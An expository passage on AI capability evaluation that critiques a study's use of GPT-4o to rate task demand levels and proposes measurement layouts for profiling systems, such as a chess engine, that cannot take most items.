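The ratings in Zhou and colleagues' study came from a language model, GPT-4o, so the researchers checked them against human ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three raters for each, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually good enough. The human raters' agreement with one another before their discussion was slightly lower, at 0.83. Some had misread terms or lacked the knowledge to judge hard items, and some were probably tired.

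This check shows that GPT-4o applied the scales much as their authors would, but not that the levels mean what they should. The paper suggests that the classic false-belief test, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved, might be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand could solve a level 4 item, yet most children pass the test by the time they start school. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that raters respond to how sophisticated a question looks as well as to how many people could answer it.

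GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the study, and its results were the easiest to predict. The main reason is unlikely to be that it rated items by how hard it found them, because its results were also among the easiest to predict for the two methods that didn't use its ratings.

A more basic difficulty is that tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a machine. Any calculator program can multiply two 20-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do mentally. Zhou and colleagues also mention the opposite case, where language models solve university mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic. If a system's success barely falls as the rated demand rises, the scale doesn't describe what is hard for the system, and the tester shouldn't report an ability from it. The tester has to repeat this check for every new kind of system.

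A purpose-built program might pass the check by accident. If its author wrote routines for all the easy puzzle types and only a few of the hard ones, its success rate would fall steadily as demand rose, and its profile would show a respectable reasoning ability. The scale for unusual items is meant to detect familiarity, but it could miss this case because it gives each item the same rating for all systems. A puzzle that is rare on the internet can still be of a type that the program's author practised on.

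### Profiles for systems that can't take most items

Ninety of the 100 puzzles are in English, which the chess engine can't read. A tester who counts those as failures might find that the engine solves almost none of the items rated level 3 for spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' procedure would keep such an item even if it also demands level 2 verbal comprehension, because its spatial demand is larger. That works for chatbots, which can nearly always meet the smaller demand, but it would make the chess engine's inability to read look like an inability to reason about space.

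A measurement layout can represent this case better. If a task requires both reading and spatial reasoning, the layout multiplies the two abilities, so when reading is zero the product is zero whatever the engine's spatial ability. The failures then give no information about spatial reasoning, and the program should leave that estimate as uncertain as it was before. The profile would show a low value for reading and a wide range for spatial reasoning. The tester could narrow that range only with items the engine can accept as input, such as spatial problems presented as positions on a board.
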